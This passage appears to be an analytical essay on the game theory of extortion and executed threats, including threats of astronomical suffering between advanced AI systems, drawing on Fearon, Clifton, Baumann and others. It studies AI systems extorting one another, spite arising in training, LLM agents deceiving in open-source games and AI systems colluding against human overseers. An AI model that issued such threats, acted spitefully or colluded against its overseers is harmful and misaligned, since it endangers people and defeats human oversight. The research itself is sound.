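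Potential targets can protect themselves by agreeing to punish anyone who extorts one of them, which lowers r1 for every threatener. Criminal law already does this, and Baumann thinks it works reasonably well because most people are averse to risk. But such an agreement is a public good. Every potential target benefits whether or not it contributes, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. The most vulnerable agents have the most reason to contribute, while an agent confident that it will always be the threatener has none. Punishers also need a reliable way to identify extortionists, or members could extort each other with false accusations.

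Free-riding can sometimes work in the targets' favour. If Alice used a single threat to demand money from ten people who shared a value, each would be tempted to refuse and hope that the others paid. Each would also worry that Alice would carry out the threat even if they paid, because someone else had refused. Both considerations make them less likely to pay.

A target can also make itself less worth threatening. Baumann suggests building up assets that a threatener can't take. If Bob had a doctorate instead of money, and Alice had a button that erased it, she would still have nothing to demand from him. A target can also hide its values, so that a threatener can't find the most effective threat. Baumann writes that this lowers both r2 and t, but the claim about r2 looks like a slip, since a weaker threat makes refusing less bad relative to paying, which raises r2.

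### When causing harm costs almost nothing

In the thousand-star example, the paperclip maximiser demands 100 stars and gives up ten if it carries out its threat. Its r1 is therefore 10, and it gains on average if the compassionate system yields with a probability above one in eleven. If the maximiser needed only a hundredth of a star to create enough suffering, r1 would be 10,000. It would then gain on average even if 999 out of every 1,000 targets refused, and if it carried out its threat after each refusal, it would carry out almost every threat.

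When causing harm takes few resources, a threatener also avoids most of the trade-off in choosing the size of a threat. Alice has to consider what she would lose by destroying more of Bob's money, but a threatener that can add another billion suffering minds with almost no extra resources can keep enlarging the threat until r2 is close to zero, as long as the target still believes it.

Threats that are almost free to carry out already exist on a small scale. The cryptocurrency Ethereum relies on operators called validators, each of whom deposits 32 units of the currency as a guarantee of good behaviour. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if an attacker steals the key that a validator uses to sign its work. The attacker can't withdraw the deposit with this key, but can use it to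 break the rules in the validator's name, and the network then destroys at least one thirty-second of the deposit. The penalty rises with the number of validators punished around the same time, and can take the whole deposit if they hold a third of the total, so an attacker with more keys can make a worse threat against each victim. In the paper's model, the victim bears all the financial risk and does best to pay the ransom in full. This holds only if paying ends the threat, so the attack in the paper lets the validator leave the network for good once the ransom arrives. Baumann's r2 also assumes that yielding ends the threat, because it counts the loss from yielding only once.

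If a threatener loses nothing directly by causing harm, only what others would do in response keeps r1 down. If Alice could press her button for free, Bob's counterthreat would still cost her $2,000, so r1 would be 0.5. Retaliation could deter a paperclip maximiser with 400 stars, because it has many factories to lose. An AI system that expects its developers to shut it down anyway may have nothing to lose, and threatening to shut it down wouldn't deter it. Baumann suggests ensuring that all future agents are vulnerable or risk-averse enough for deterrence to work on them.

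The ratios don't cover a threatener that enjoys causing suffering. Such a threatener would be better off carrying out the threat than doing nothing, so c1 would be higher than b1 and r1 would be negative. Shavell and Spier also analysed these threats. If the game has a fixed number of rounds, the victim pays nothing, because no payment can buy lasting safety, and the threatener carries out the threat. If the game can continue indefinitely, the victim may make a stream of payments, and the threatener holds back because it expects more.

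## Why would a capable agent carry out a threat that has failed?

An executed threat usually leaves both sides worse off than if the target had given in or the threatener had walked away, as the case of Alice and Bob showed. Alice would not have bound herself to press the button if she had known that Bob would refuse, and Bob would have given in if he had known that she had bound herself. Two agents who foresaw each other perfectly would never reach this outcome, and very capable AI systems might be expected to come close to perfect foresight, so anyone who thinks executed threats are likely has to explain what would go wrong.

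### The same puzzle about war

War raises the same question. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that fighting always costs something, so two states would do better to agree beforehand on whatever a war would decide. In his example, two people have to divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each at least $31.

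Suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the war would cost them fractions cA and cB of the disputed territory's value, respectively. If neither side likes gambling, both prefer peace to war whenever A's share of the territory lies between p − cA and p + cB. Higher costs of war widen this range. An explanation of war between rational states has to show why they fail to agree on any division within it.

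A threat leaves at least as much room for a bargain as a war does, since Alice and Bob would both prefer any payment between nothing and $10,000 to having the button pressed. But carrying out a threat is harder to explain in one respect, because a state that fights may win the territory it wanted, while Alice can't get Bob's $1,000 by destroying it.

In the sequence of posts *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask when engineers could usefully do something about conflict between AI systems, which depends on why such systems would fight. In one of the posts, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. He lists three main causes of costly conflict between agents that maximise expected utility: private information, an inability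 to commit to a settlement, and commitments that turn out to be incompatible. Preferences such as spite, which make conflict less bad for the agent that has them, aggravate all three.

Clifton believes the full version of this list is complete apart from a few implausible cases, though his argument is informal. The list includes incompatible commitments, which Fearon left out of his own because he assumed that rational states would coordinate on a good outcome whenever one was available. Fearon's third cause was disputes over things that nobody can divide, but he doubted that it mattered much. Stars and money are easy to divide, and side payments can usually make up the difference when something isn't. Lotteries can also work, and Mafia families have used them to share out construction contracts.

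Both lists cover only rational agents who suffer the consequences of their own decisions. Fearon deliberately left out leaders who order wars while soldiers and citizens suffer the consequences, although he thought such cases very important in practice. A ruler who could shift the harm of carrying out a threat onto others would have much less reason to avoid carrying it out.

### Private information

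Private information is what one party knows about its own costs, strength or resolve and the other doesn't. It can't explain conflict by itself, because the parties could tell each other what they know. Fearon argues that they often can't do so believably, since each has a reason to exaggerate. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing, and the warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

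Sometimes a party could prove its strength, but doing so would weaken it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could have corrected the Russians only by explaining how it planned to win, which would have made winning less likely.

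Both sides of a threat have something to hide. The threatener knows whether it has bound itself, and a bluffer will claim that it has. In the thousand-star example, the paperclip maximiser was telling the truth, but it could not make its claim sound different from a lie. The target knows how bad the threatened harm would be for it, and it gains by pretending to care less.

A party can make a claim believable by doing something a less resolute party would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops. Fearon notes that such signals can make war more likely, because they work by creating a real risk of it. He also suggests that a small country may fight a losing war against a large one to gain a reputation among onlookers for being hard to subjugate. A target might refuse a believable threat for the same reason, accepting the harm so that it faces fewer demands later.

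### An illustrative model of private information

A simple model with invented numbers shows how often a threatener would carry out its threats if it knew everything except how much the target stood to lose. The target would lose v if the threat were carried out, and only the target knows v. The threatener considers every value of v between 0 and 1 equally likely. It demands d and has bound itself to carry out the threat if the target refuses, although it would lose k by doing so. The target knows the threatener is bound, so it pays if v is greater than d and refuses otherwise.

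The target therefore pays with probability 1 − d and refuses with probability d, and the threatener's average gain is

d(1 − d) − kd = d(1 − k − d).

This is greatest when d = (1 − k)/2. The target refuses with probability d, so at this value the threatener has to carry out its threat with probability (1 − k)/2.

| Cost of execution, k | Best demand, d | Chance of execution | Threatener's average gain | Average harm to the target from execution |
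|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Neither side makes a mistake here. With k = 0.2, the threatener could demand 0.1 instead of 0.4 and carry out its threat only one time in ten, but its average gain would fall from 0.16 to 0.07. It accepts having to carry out the threat more often because it earns more from the targets who pay. Fearon found the same trade-off in a model in which one state seizes territory without knowing how costly its rival would find a war. Under broad conditions, the first state's best choice carries some risk of war unless its own costs are too large.

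A target with v = 0.3 refuses the demand of 0.4 and loses 0.3, and the threatener loses 0.2 by carrying out the threat. Both would have preferred a payment of 0.2. But if the threatener lowered its demand for any target that claimed to have little to lose, every target would make that claim. Fearon allowed the rival state in his model to make an announcement before the seizure, and found that the risk of war stays the same if the announcement doesn't itself change either side's payoffs.

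Only the targets who would lose least refuse. Their losses lie between 0 and d and average d/2. They make up a share d of all targets, so the average harm per encounter is d²/2, or 0.08 when d = 0.4. If 40 per cent of targets refused for reasons unrelated to their loss, the average loss among them would be 0.5 and the harm per encounter would be 0.2, two and a half times as much. Such targets might refuse all threats on principle, or mistake real threats for bluffs. In the thousand-star example, the compassionate system mistook a real threat for a bluff with 10^16 minds at stake.

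Even the lower figure is less reassuring than it looks, because v measures the target's loss, not the victims' suffering. If targets differ in how many minds the threatener could hurt, the targets who refuse are those with the fewest potential victims. But if the threatener makes the same threat against the same 10^16 minds each time, and targets differ only in how much they care, then the targets who care least are the ones who refuse, and every refusal causes the same suffering.

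The limit of one execution in two also depends on all losses between 0 and 1 being equally likely. Suppose that nine targets in ten would lose 0.1, the tenth would lose 2, and k is 0.05. If the threatener demands just under 0.1, every target complies and it gains about 0.1 per encounter. If it demands just under 2, only one target in ten complies, and it gains about 0.2 per encounter minus 0.045 for carrying out the other threats, or about 0.155. The threatener therefore does better with the large demand, even though it then carries out nine threats in ten. This example may be closer to the truth if a few agents care a great deal about digital suffering and most care little.

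### Settlements that nobody can enforce

Two parties may understand each other perfectly and still fail to settle, because one of them would have a reason to break the agreement later. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot, or wait to see whether he keeps it, because a single betrayal would be fatal.

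Bob's $1,000 is well spent only if Alice keeps a promise to leave him alone afterwards. She may be able to rig her button to fire if he refuses, but have no way to stop herself from making another demand next week. A threatener that can commit to causing harm but not to stopping once it is paid will be refused more often.

Giving in can also make the threatener stronger. Fearon works out what happens when a rising power can't promise to restrain itself. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 per year to whoever holds it, and each values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's, so holding it for ever is worth 10. A war would reduce the declining state's total gains by 2. Its rival would have a 40 per cent chance of winning this year and a 60 per cent chance from next year on.

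- If the declining state fights now, it gets 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 on average.
- If it waits, the rival will use its new strength to demand 80 per cent of the territory, the most that the declining state would accept without fighting. Even if the rival gave up the whole territory for the first year, waiting would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.8.

So the declining state attacks. Fearon stresses that it does this because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, not because it expects to be attacked.

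If the compassionate system in the thousand-star example hands over 100 stars, it and the maximiser will have 500 each, and the next demand will come from an equally large rival. The compassionate system could reasonably prefer to refuse now and suffer the consequences, or to attack, even if it is certain the threat is real. An enforceable promise by the maximiser to make no further demands would remove this reason for refusing.

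*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's framework to a war between humans and AI systems with broadly human abilities. It argues that both kinds of failure are especially likely in that case, because the capabilities of AI systems are hard to measure, their inner workings are hard to interpret, and a shift in power between the two sides would undermine any bargain.

### Incompatible commitments

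Suppose Alice rigs her button before she approaches anyone, because she expects half her targets to pay. This is sensible, since she gains on average if more than one in three do. Suppose Bob has already bound himself to refuse every demand, because he thinks fewer than one threatener in ten would really carry out a threat. Given that belief, refusing is better for him than paying. Then Alice approaches Bob, he refuses, and the button fires.

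Neither side lied, and each might have known exactly how much money the other had, but neither knew of a commitment the other had already made. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each keeps going because the other will probably swerve. He describes agents that commit in advance to accept only certain settlements and to punish anyone who offers less. An agent that accepts a narrower range of settlements gets better deals when others give way, but runs a greater risk of a clash.

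Clifton regards this as the hardest cause to remove. Better ways to prove one's strength or keep one's promises don't help, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Each may also gain by committing first, and the resulting commitment race raises questions in decision theory.

Clifton suggests that conditional commitments could reduce the risk. Alice and Bob might each add a clause under which, if their commitments clash, they try a second bargaining procedure before anyone presses a button, and a third if the second fails. This works only if both have such clauses and the clauses are compatible. He also mentions surrogate goals, which would make a clash less harmful without preventing it.

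### Spite and other preferences that make conflict cheap

An agent might carry out a failed threat out of spite. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This includes a general wish to harm others, a wish for revenge on those who seem to have done wrong, and hostility to a particular group. A spiteful agent minds a destructive conflict less, because its opponent's losses partly make up for its own.

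The private-information model can include a threatener that values every unit the target loses, by paying or by suffering the harm, at half a unit of its own gain. With k = 0.2, its best demand rises from 0.4 to 0.52. It carries out 52 per cent of its threats instead of 40, and the average harm rises from 0.08 to about 0.135. If v is above 0.4, it also needs no device to bind itself, because the satisfaction of causing the harm outweighs the cost.

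Clifton describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish an opponent indefinitely than accept less than their preferred settlement. If two of them meet and want different settlements, they behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to. Agents that like taking risks are also more willing to gamble on a conflict. Clifton thinks any agent would probably see some downside to conflict. He worries more about milder versions of these preferences, because they leave fewer settlements that an agent prefers to fighting.

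Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could make an AI system spiteful. Training may reward spite because others give way to an agent that seems willing to bear large losses. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, lowering the others' scores helps an agent as much as raising its own. A system may copy spite from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. Or its training may generalise badly. For example, agents may learn to cooperate under threat of a drastic punishment that nobody ever triggers in training, so training never corrects them if the punishment is far too harsh.

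Human behavior lends some support to this last worry. Macé and colleagues cite a review which found that people taking revenge don't seem to think about deterrence, and sometimes act in ways that make no sense as deterrence. But a general wish to seriously harm everyone is rare in people, and none of this shows how often training would produce spite in an AI system.

Macé and colleagues propose modest remedies. Developers could select agents on their own scores instead of their rank, use fewer games that one player can win only at another's expense, and filter spiteful examples out of human feedback. But a system that seems less spiteful might receive worse offers from its rivals, since they would have less to fear from it. The researchers expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know how spiteful a system is. They think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to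 do good than harm, and they are not confident that developers could reduce it in a system whose goals had already gone wrong.

### How AI systems might settle

Clifton sees some reason for optimism, because AI systems may be much better than people at proving what they know and keeping their promises. Two systems could let each other inspect copies of themselves. They could also jointly build a successor system whose goal is to carry out their treaty, so neither would have to trust the other to keep it.

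Inspection would prevent some mistakes almost automatically. If a threatener could prove that it had bound itself to carry out its threat, it would do so, and targets could then assume that anyone who offered no proof was bluffing. Economists call this unravelling, because each party that reveals its strength makes the silence of the rest more suspicious. Unravelling would have prevented the refusal in the thousand-star example.

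Unravelling can fail when proving one fact would also reveal another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which one country offers another a share of a disputed territory without knowing whether the other's army is strong or weak. The second country has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors assessing its army would learn which, so even a strong country refuses inspection. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little, and a strong country fights.

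DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each side reveal its secrets only to an opponent whose commitments it has checked. They imagine AI systems placing copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code but can't act on the world. The copies report only what the agreement allows, and the box deletes its contents if any copy tries to send out more. They prove that, with this ability, any settlement can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each party at least what it could secure if the others set out to punish it, and that an efficient settlement is always among these.

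That condition is weak when one party can do terrible harm. Alice can leave Bob with nothing, so a settlement in which he pays her $9,900 would satisfy the condition. The theorem shows that the parties can avoid the destruction, but it doesn't favour fair terms over extortionate ones.

In the illustrative model with k = 0.2, suppose that a target whose loss is smaller than the demand can prove this and settle by paying half that loss. If the threatener kept its demand at 0.4, it would carry out no threats and no one would be worse off. But because refusals would no longer cost the threatener anything, it would do best to raise its demand to two-thirds. It would still carry out no threats, but its average gain would roughly double, from 0.16 to 0.33, and the targets' average loss would rise slightly, from 0.32 to 0.33.

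Computer scientists have studied simpler cases in which programs read each other's code before acting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. But if both players submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, they cooperate, and neither gains by submitting anything else. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, extend this approach to programs with only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. This worries them because AI systems might cooperate with each other against human overseers.

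The Prisoner's Dilemma has no threatener, so these results bear only indirectly on extortion. Readable code also does not guarantee honesty. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models played games by submitting programs, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged.

### Why they may still fail to settle

Clifton thinks these solutions are most likely to fail early in the development of advanced AI. Building a more transparent successor may take time, and a system that stops to do so might fall behind a rival. Early systems may also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect an opponent or redesign themselves, in which case they would bargain little better than people do.

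Even very advanced systems may be limited by computation. Clifton gives the example of two complex civilisations in the far future. Each could find out how willing the other was to fight only by running simulations that take a lot of computation, and would also have to check that what the other disclosed was true. Threats of astronomical suffering are most plausible between agents like these.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also point out that, in practice, an agent would have to show that the code it shared actually governed its behaviour. Its commitments might be hidden in the vast set of numbers that make up a neural network, and a system that another company trained separately might be unable to read them. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their scheme as an idealised standard, since no present institution or AI system is transparent enough to meet it.

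Partial progress could make matters worse. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could embolden threateners, so that they carry out more threats. He supports this only by mentioning CLR's internal game-theoretic modelling, but the illustrative model gives the same result if the threatener's device for binding itself works with probability c and the threatener otherwise backs down at no cost. The target now pays only if c times v is greater than the demand. The best demand becomes c(1 − k)/2, so a less reliable threatener asks for less, and when k is 0.2, 40 per cent of targets refuse whatever the value of c. Only a share c of those refusals end in execution, so the threatener carries out more threats as c rises.

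With a device that works half the time, the threatener therefore carries out the threat in 20 per cent of encounters, and with a perfect one, in 40 per cent. The perfect device also doubles the average harm, from 0.04 to 0.08, and the threatener's average gain, from 0.08 to 0.16. If targets could also prove their losses and settle, no threats would be carried out. In this model, a developer who improved only a system's ability to bind itself would make executed threats more common, at least until systems could also disclose what they knew.

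## Does a policy of never yielding lead to fewer executed threats?

A refusal policy is a commitment never to yield to threats. Governments that promise not to pay ransoms have adopted one, at least on paper. If no target ever yields, nobody gains by making a threat, so threats should stop. But a threatener that has already committed to following through will harm anyone who refuses, so any threat still made against a refuser is carried out. Whether the policy does more good than harm depends mostly on how many targets adopt it and how many threateners respond to it.

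### An illustrative model of refusal

Suppose a share q of targets refuse every threat and the rest always pay. Threateners know q but can't tell which targets are which. A threatener gains g if its target pays. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, as it has bound itself to do, and loses k. Its average gain is

(1 − q)g − qk,

which is above zero only while q is below g/(g + k). For Alice, g is 1,000 and k is 500, so the limit is two thirds.

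If every threatener is like Alice, they all make threats while q is below two thirds, and a share q of those threats is executed. Above two thirds, they all stop making threats. Raising the share of refusers from 20 to 60 per cent would therefore triple the number of executed threats, but raising it further to 70 per cent would reduce that number to zero.

The refusal rate needed to deter threats is higher when the threatener loses less by carrying them out. For the paperclip maximiser in the thousand-star example, it is about 91 per cent. If refusal were just below that level, such threateners would carry out about nine threats in ten. Retaliation lowers the required rate. Bob's counterthreat raises Alice's k from 500 to 2,500, and if every target who refused had such a counterthreat, Alice would stop making threats once 29 per cent of targets refused.

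Real threateners would differ in how much they lose by carrying out a threat. Suppose this loss, as a fraction of what they gain if the target yields (k/g), is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share q of targets refuse, a threatener makes threats only when its k/g is below (1 − q)/q. Until half of targets refuse, every threatener meets this condition, and executed threats per encounter equal q. Beyond one half, only a share (1 − q)/q of threateners still make threats. Targets refuse a share q of these threats, so executed threats per encounter equal 1 − q. Executed threats therefore peak when half of targets refuse, then fall, reaching zero only when all refuse.

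With threateners like these, executed threats are most common when half of targets refuse to yield. Raising refusal from 20 to 60 per cent doubles executed threats, and they do not fall below their original level until refusal passes 80 per cent. Where the peak falls depends on the range of costs. If k/g were spread evenly from 0 to 2, executed threats would peak when a third of targets refused, at one encounter in three. If it ranged only from 0 to 0.1, which is more likely when harm takes few resources, the peak would come at 91 per cent refusal.

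Some threateners may make threats however many targets refuse. Call their share s, and let the others' costs vary between 0 and 1 as before. Executed threats still equal q up to one half, but beyond it they equal

s·q + (1 − s)(1 − q).

Each additional percentage point of refusal adds s points of executed threats and removes 1 − s, so more refusal reduces executed threats only when s is below one half.

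| Targets that refuse | Executed threats if all threateners are like Alice | If k/g varies from 0 to 1 | If it varies and 10% threaten regardless | If it varies and 60% threaten regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 42% | 52% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 26% | 56% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 60% |

Even if every target refused, a share s of encounters would still end in an executed threat, because some threateners threaten regardless. If 10 per cent of threateners do so and only 5 per cent of targets refuse today, persuading every target to refuse would double the number of executed threats. If 20 per cent refuse today, refusal has to rise above 87.5 per cent before executed threats fall below today's number.

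### Who would threaten regardless?

*To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) asks when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate with hostage-takers. According to *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003), the policy works in that analysis only under four conditions: the terrorists believe the pledge, both sides have all the relevant information, the terrorists gain only if their demands are met, and the government spends enough on prevention that abductions fail. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these holds in practice. The last would also make the pledge almost redundant, because there would be no hostages to negotiate over.

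The condition about gains matters most for s-risks. A fanatical group may profit from the publicity or martyrs that a failed abduction brings, so a government's refusal doesn't deter it. Refusal similarly doesn't deter a spiteful threatener, who values the harm itself.

Ordinary self-interest can have the same effect. One reader of *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post on bargaining, cautioned against ignoring "threats" such as a lender's warning that it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The lender gets its money back by taking the house, so k is negative and the borrower's refusal doesn't deter it. The reader argued that this isn't really a threat, since the lender is only promising to do what would be in its interest anyway. That seems right, but an agent with a refusal policy still has to notice the difference, because it suffers the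 consequences every time it refuses such a demand by mistake.

Threateners with an audience are harder to classify, because they may want to make an example of a refuser. If Alice spends $500 to ruin a known refuser, she comes out $500 ahead if this persuades just one other target to pay. So she may attack a refuser even if nearly everyone else refuses too. She stops only if she expects no one to give in afterward.

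A threatener might also choose not to find out whether its target refuses to yield. A reader of *Research priorities for preventing threats* suggested that an AI system could commit to making a threat whatever its target had committed to, and make this believable by never reading the target's code. This would benefit the threatener only if targets gave in because they expected it to make the threat regardless. But targets adopt refusal policies in the hope that threateners will adjust, so each side wants the other to adjust. People disagree about whether a better decision theory would settle this in the target's favour.

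Refusal deprives threateners of money they would otherwise have extorted, so they have a reason to look for ways around it. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, point out that a commitment never to give in harms the other player, whereas a surrogate goal doesn't. The share s may therefore grow as refusal spreads, but the model treats the two as independent.

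### Refusing only often enough

In the model, threats can be unprofitable even if targets sometimes yield. If each target refused at random, with a probability slightly above g/(g + k), threats would be as unprofitable as if that share of targets always refused. The post on bargaining takes this idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, and applies it to the game of Chicken. A driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves, compared with 2 under a fair arrangement, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. If the other driver swerves 97 per cent of the time, the committed driver gets slightly less than 2 on average and would have done better to cooperate.

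Swerving 97 per cent of the time is much safer than never swerving against a driver who will go straight regardless, because it leads to a crash in 3 per cent of encounters instead of all of them. If a tenth of all drivers went straight regardless, it would reduce crashes with them from 100 to 3 in every thousand encounters.

The policy works this well because a crash is so bad for the driver making the threat. A target of the paperclip maximiser would have to refuse more than 91 per cent of the time, so it would gain little by yielding occasionally. The target would also have to know what the threatener stood to gain and lose. The post recommends that a target who knows nothing about this refuse. Threateners would also have to believe that the target really chooses at random. Another reader asked how anyone could announce such a policy in real life without being accused of gambling with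 lives.

### Visible and hidden refusal

The model assumes that threateners can't tell which targets will refuse. If they could, those who respond to incentives would threaten only targets who pay, and all executed threats would come from the share s who threaten regardless. With half of targets refusing and s at 10 per cent, executed threats would fall from 50 per cent of encounters to 5 per cent. Being able to recognise refusers makes the most difference when only some targets refuse, because once everyone refuses there are no payers to distinguish them from.

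Research on burglary and car theft offers a comparison. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* argues that visible measures such as barbed wire and deadbolts may shift crime to people without them, while hidden ones may protect everyone, because criminals can't tell beforehand who has them. Its example is Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Installing one doesn't make thieves less likely to steal that particular car, so if it reduces theft overall, other people benefit. Hotte and Van Ypersele's *Individual Protection Against Property Crime* reaches a similar result for protection in general. It finds that visible protection deters attacks on its owner but always leaves others worse off, while hidden protection deters crime in general but not attacks on its owner in particular.

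A hidden policy of refusal is worse for the person who adopts it than a hidden transmitter, which at least helps the owner recover the car. If Bob secretly decides never to pay, Alice is just as likely to threaten him as before, and he loses $10,000 instead of $1,000 when she does. His refusal slightly lowers the average profit of threats, which helps other targets. Each target therefore has a reason to pay and hope that others refuse, which would tend to keep q low.

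Visible refusal gives Bob some protection, and the threats he avoids go to targets who give in. In the model, this causes no executions and gives those targets a reason to refuse visibly too, so the policy is more likely to spread until most targets have adopted it. But if some of the remaining targets are hidden refusers, some of the diverted threats will be carried out against them. An agent that cares about suffering wherever it occurs gains little if the threat it deflects is carried out against someone else.

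Sandler and Arce describe a similar problem between countries. Each country's precautions push terrorists to attack elsewhere, so countries can end up racing to be better protected than their neighbours. They report that about 40 per cent of transnational terrorist attacks targeted the United States, but that in recent years nearly all of these had taken place abroad, with the notable exception of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Threateners who can't profit from one threat may likewise look for something else the target cares about and has not protected.

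All of this assumes that threateners can tell a genuine refuser from a target that is pretending. Baumann notes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that every target would like to be thought a refuser, including those who would pay, so a threatener should believe such claims only as far as the evidence supports them. He suggests that a target can announce its policy publicly so that it would lose credibility by paying. But he adds that all the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms, and only the United States and Britain have kept it. Broken pledges like these make genuine refusers harder to identify.

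A policy of never yielding might work better for AI systems with readable code. Baumann mentions an argument that if only one side can predict the other perfectly, the more predictable side has the advantage, because the other side can verify its commitments. This would help transparent threateners as well as transparent refusers. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which encourages people to hand these decisions to AI agents. Its example of what could go wrong is a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system. An automated refusal policy would carry a similar risk, since nobody could stop it from refusing a demand it had wrongly classed as extortion.

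### Larger threats

The cases so far involve only a target that refuses every demand or one that gives in. Most real refusers probably have a breaking point, and a threatener can respond to a refusal policy by looking for it.

Suppose, as before, that it costs Alice five cents to destroy each dollar of a target's money, and that she demands $1,000. She can threaten to destroy $2,000, which would cost her $100, or $10,000, which would cost her $500. The shares of targets that refuse each threat are invented.

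| | Refuse the small threat | Refuse the large threat | Alice's average gain, small threat | Alice's average gain, large threat | Average harm from execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a campaign for refusal | 20% | 20% | $780 | $700 | $400 |
| After it | 60% | 40% | $340 | $400 | $4,000 |

The campaign leads Alice to switch from the small threat to the large one, which is now more profitable because it still works on some targets who have learned to resist the small one. She carries out twice as many threats and each does five times as much damage, so the average harm rises tenfold. The campaign also cuts her profit almost in half, and a stronger campaign might have stopped her altogether.

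Alice would gain nothing by making her threat larger if nobody's willingness to refuse depended on its size. A policy with an exception for sufficiently terrible threats therefore encourages terrible threats, but a government may find it hard to avoid making exceptions. Sandler and Arce describe an analysis by Lapan and Sandler in which a government doesn't know in advance who the hostages will be, and may regret its pledge not to negotiate if terrorists capture someone important enough. They note that the Reagan administration, which had made such a pledge, traded arms for hostages in 1985 and 1986.

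The debate over ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays, raises the same concern. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, described a group of experts who agreed on nearly 50 recommendations but not on whether to ban payments. Supporters of a ban argued that it would cut off the attackers' income. Opponents expected attackers to concentrate on hospitals, schools, energy providers and water-treatment plants, where shutdowns would be most damaging and the pressure to break the ban strongest. If these institutions also refused to pay, the attacks would do more harm than those on ordinary firms. This prediction depends on enough victims continuing to pay to keep attackers interested.

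### The cost of yielding

In the model, no threats are executed when every target pays, but this doesn't make paying the best policy. In Bob's case, each encounter costs the target $1,000 if everyone pays. If everyone refuses, a share s of encounters cost the target $10,000 and the rest cost nothing. Universal refusal is therefore cheaper for targets if fewer than 10 per cent of threateners threaten regardless.

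The comparison may come out differently for someone concerned with suffering. An executed threat mainly harms its victims, while the harm from yielding depends on what the threatener does with its gains, which it may use to back further demands.

The model also holds the number of encounters fixed, although successful threats attract more threateners. In *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks*, organisations that pay encourage attackers to launch more attacks, which raises the risk for themselves and other firms. Suppose widespread payment eventually increased the number of encounters tenfold, while 5 per cent of targets refused. Every 100 original encounters would become 1,000, with 50 executed threats. If all targets refused and 10 per cent of threateners threatened regardless, there would be only ten. But if payment didn't attract more threateners, refusal by 5 per cent of targets would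 lead to only five executed threats, fewer than under universal refusal. How strongly payment encourages new threats is an empirical question, and kidnapping and ransomware provide some evidence.

This growth would take time, whereas a refused threat does its damage immediately. Refusal is therefore hard to sustain in any single case, even when it is the better long-run policy. The delay also matters for threats of astronomical suffering, because one execution might cause more harm than the policy could prevent later.

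### Measures aimed at threateners

Instead of changing how targets respond, people could try to make threateners less willing or able to threaten. Baumann argues in *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures* that, without further information, the two approaches are about equally important. He compares them to two ways of saving lives in a war by influencing ordinary soldiers: teaching them more cautious tactics so that fewer of them die, or promoting a "live and let live" attitude so that they kill less. Across all soldiers, expected kills equal expected deaths, so preventing a randomly chosen soldier from killing saves as many lives in expectation as preventing that soldier from being killed. This holds even if a few soldiers do most of the killing.

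The argument holds only if the soldier is chosen at random. If the intervention reached only elite soldiers, who kill more often and die less often than average, it would be better to make them kill less. Baumann thinks that treating our civilisation as a random draw from all advanced civilisations may be reasonable, since we can't predict how it will differ from others. He concedes that there may be no others, or none that ours could ever interact with.

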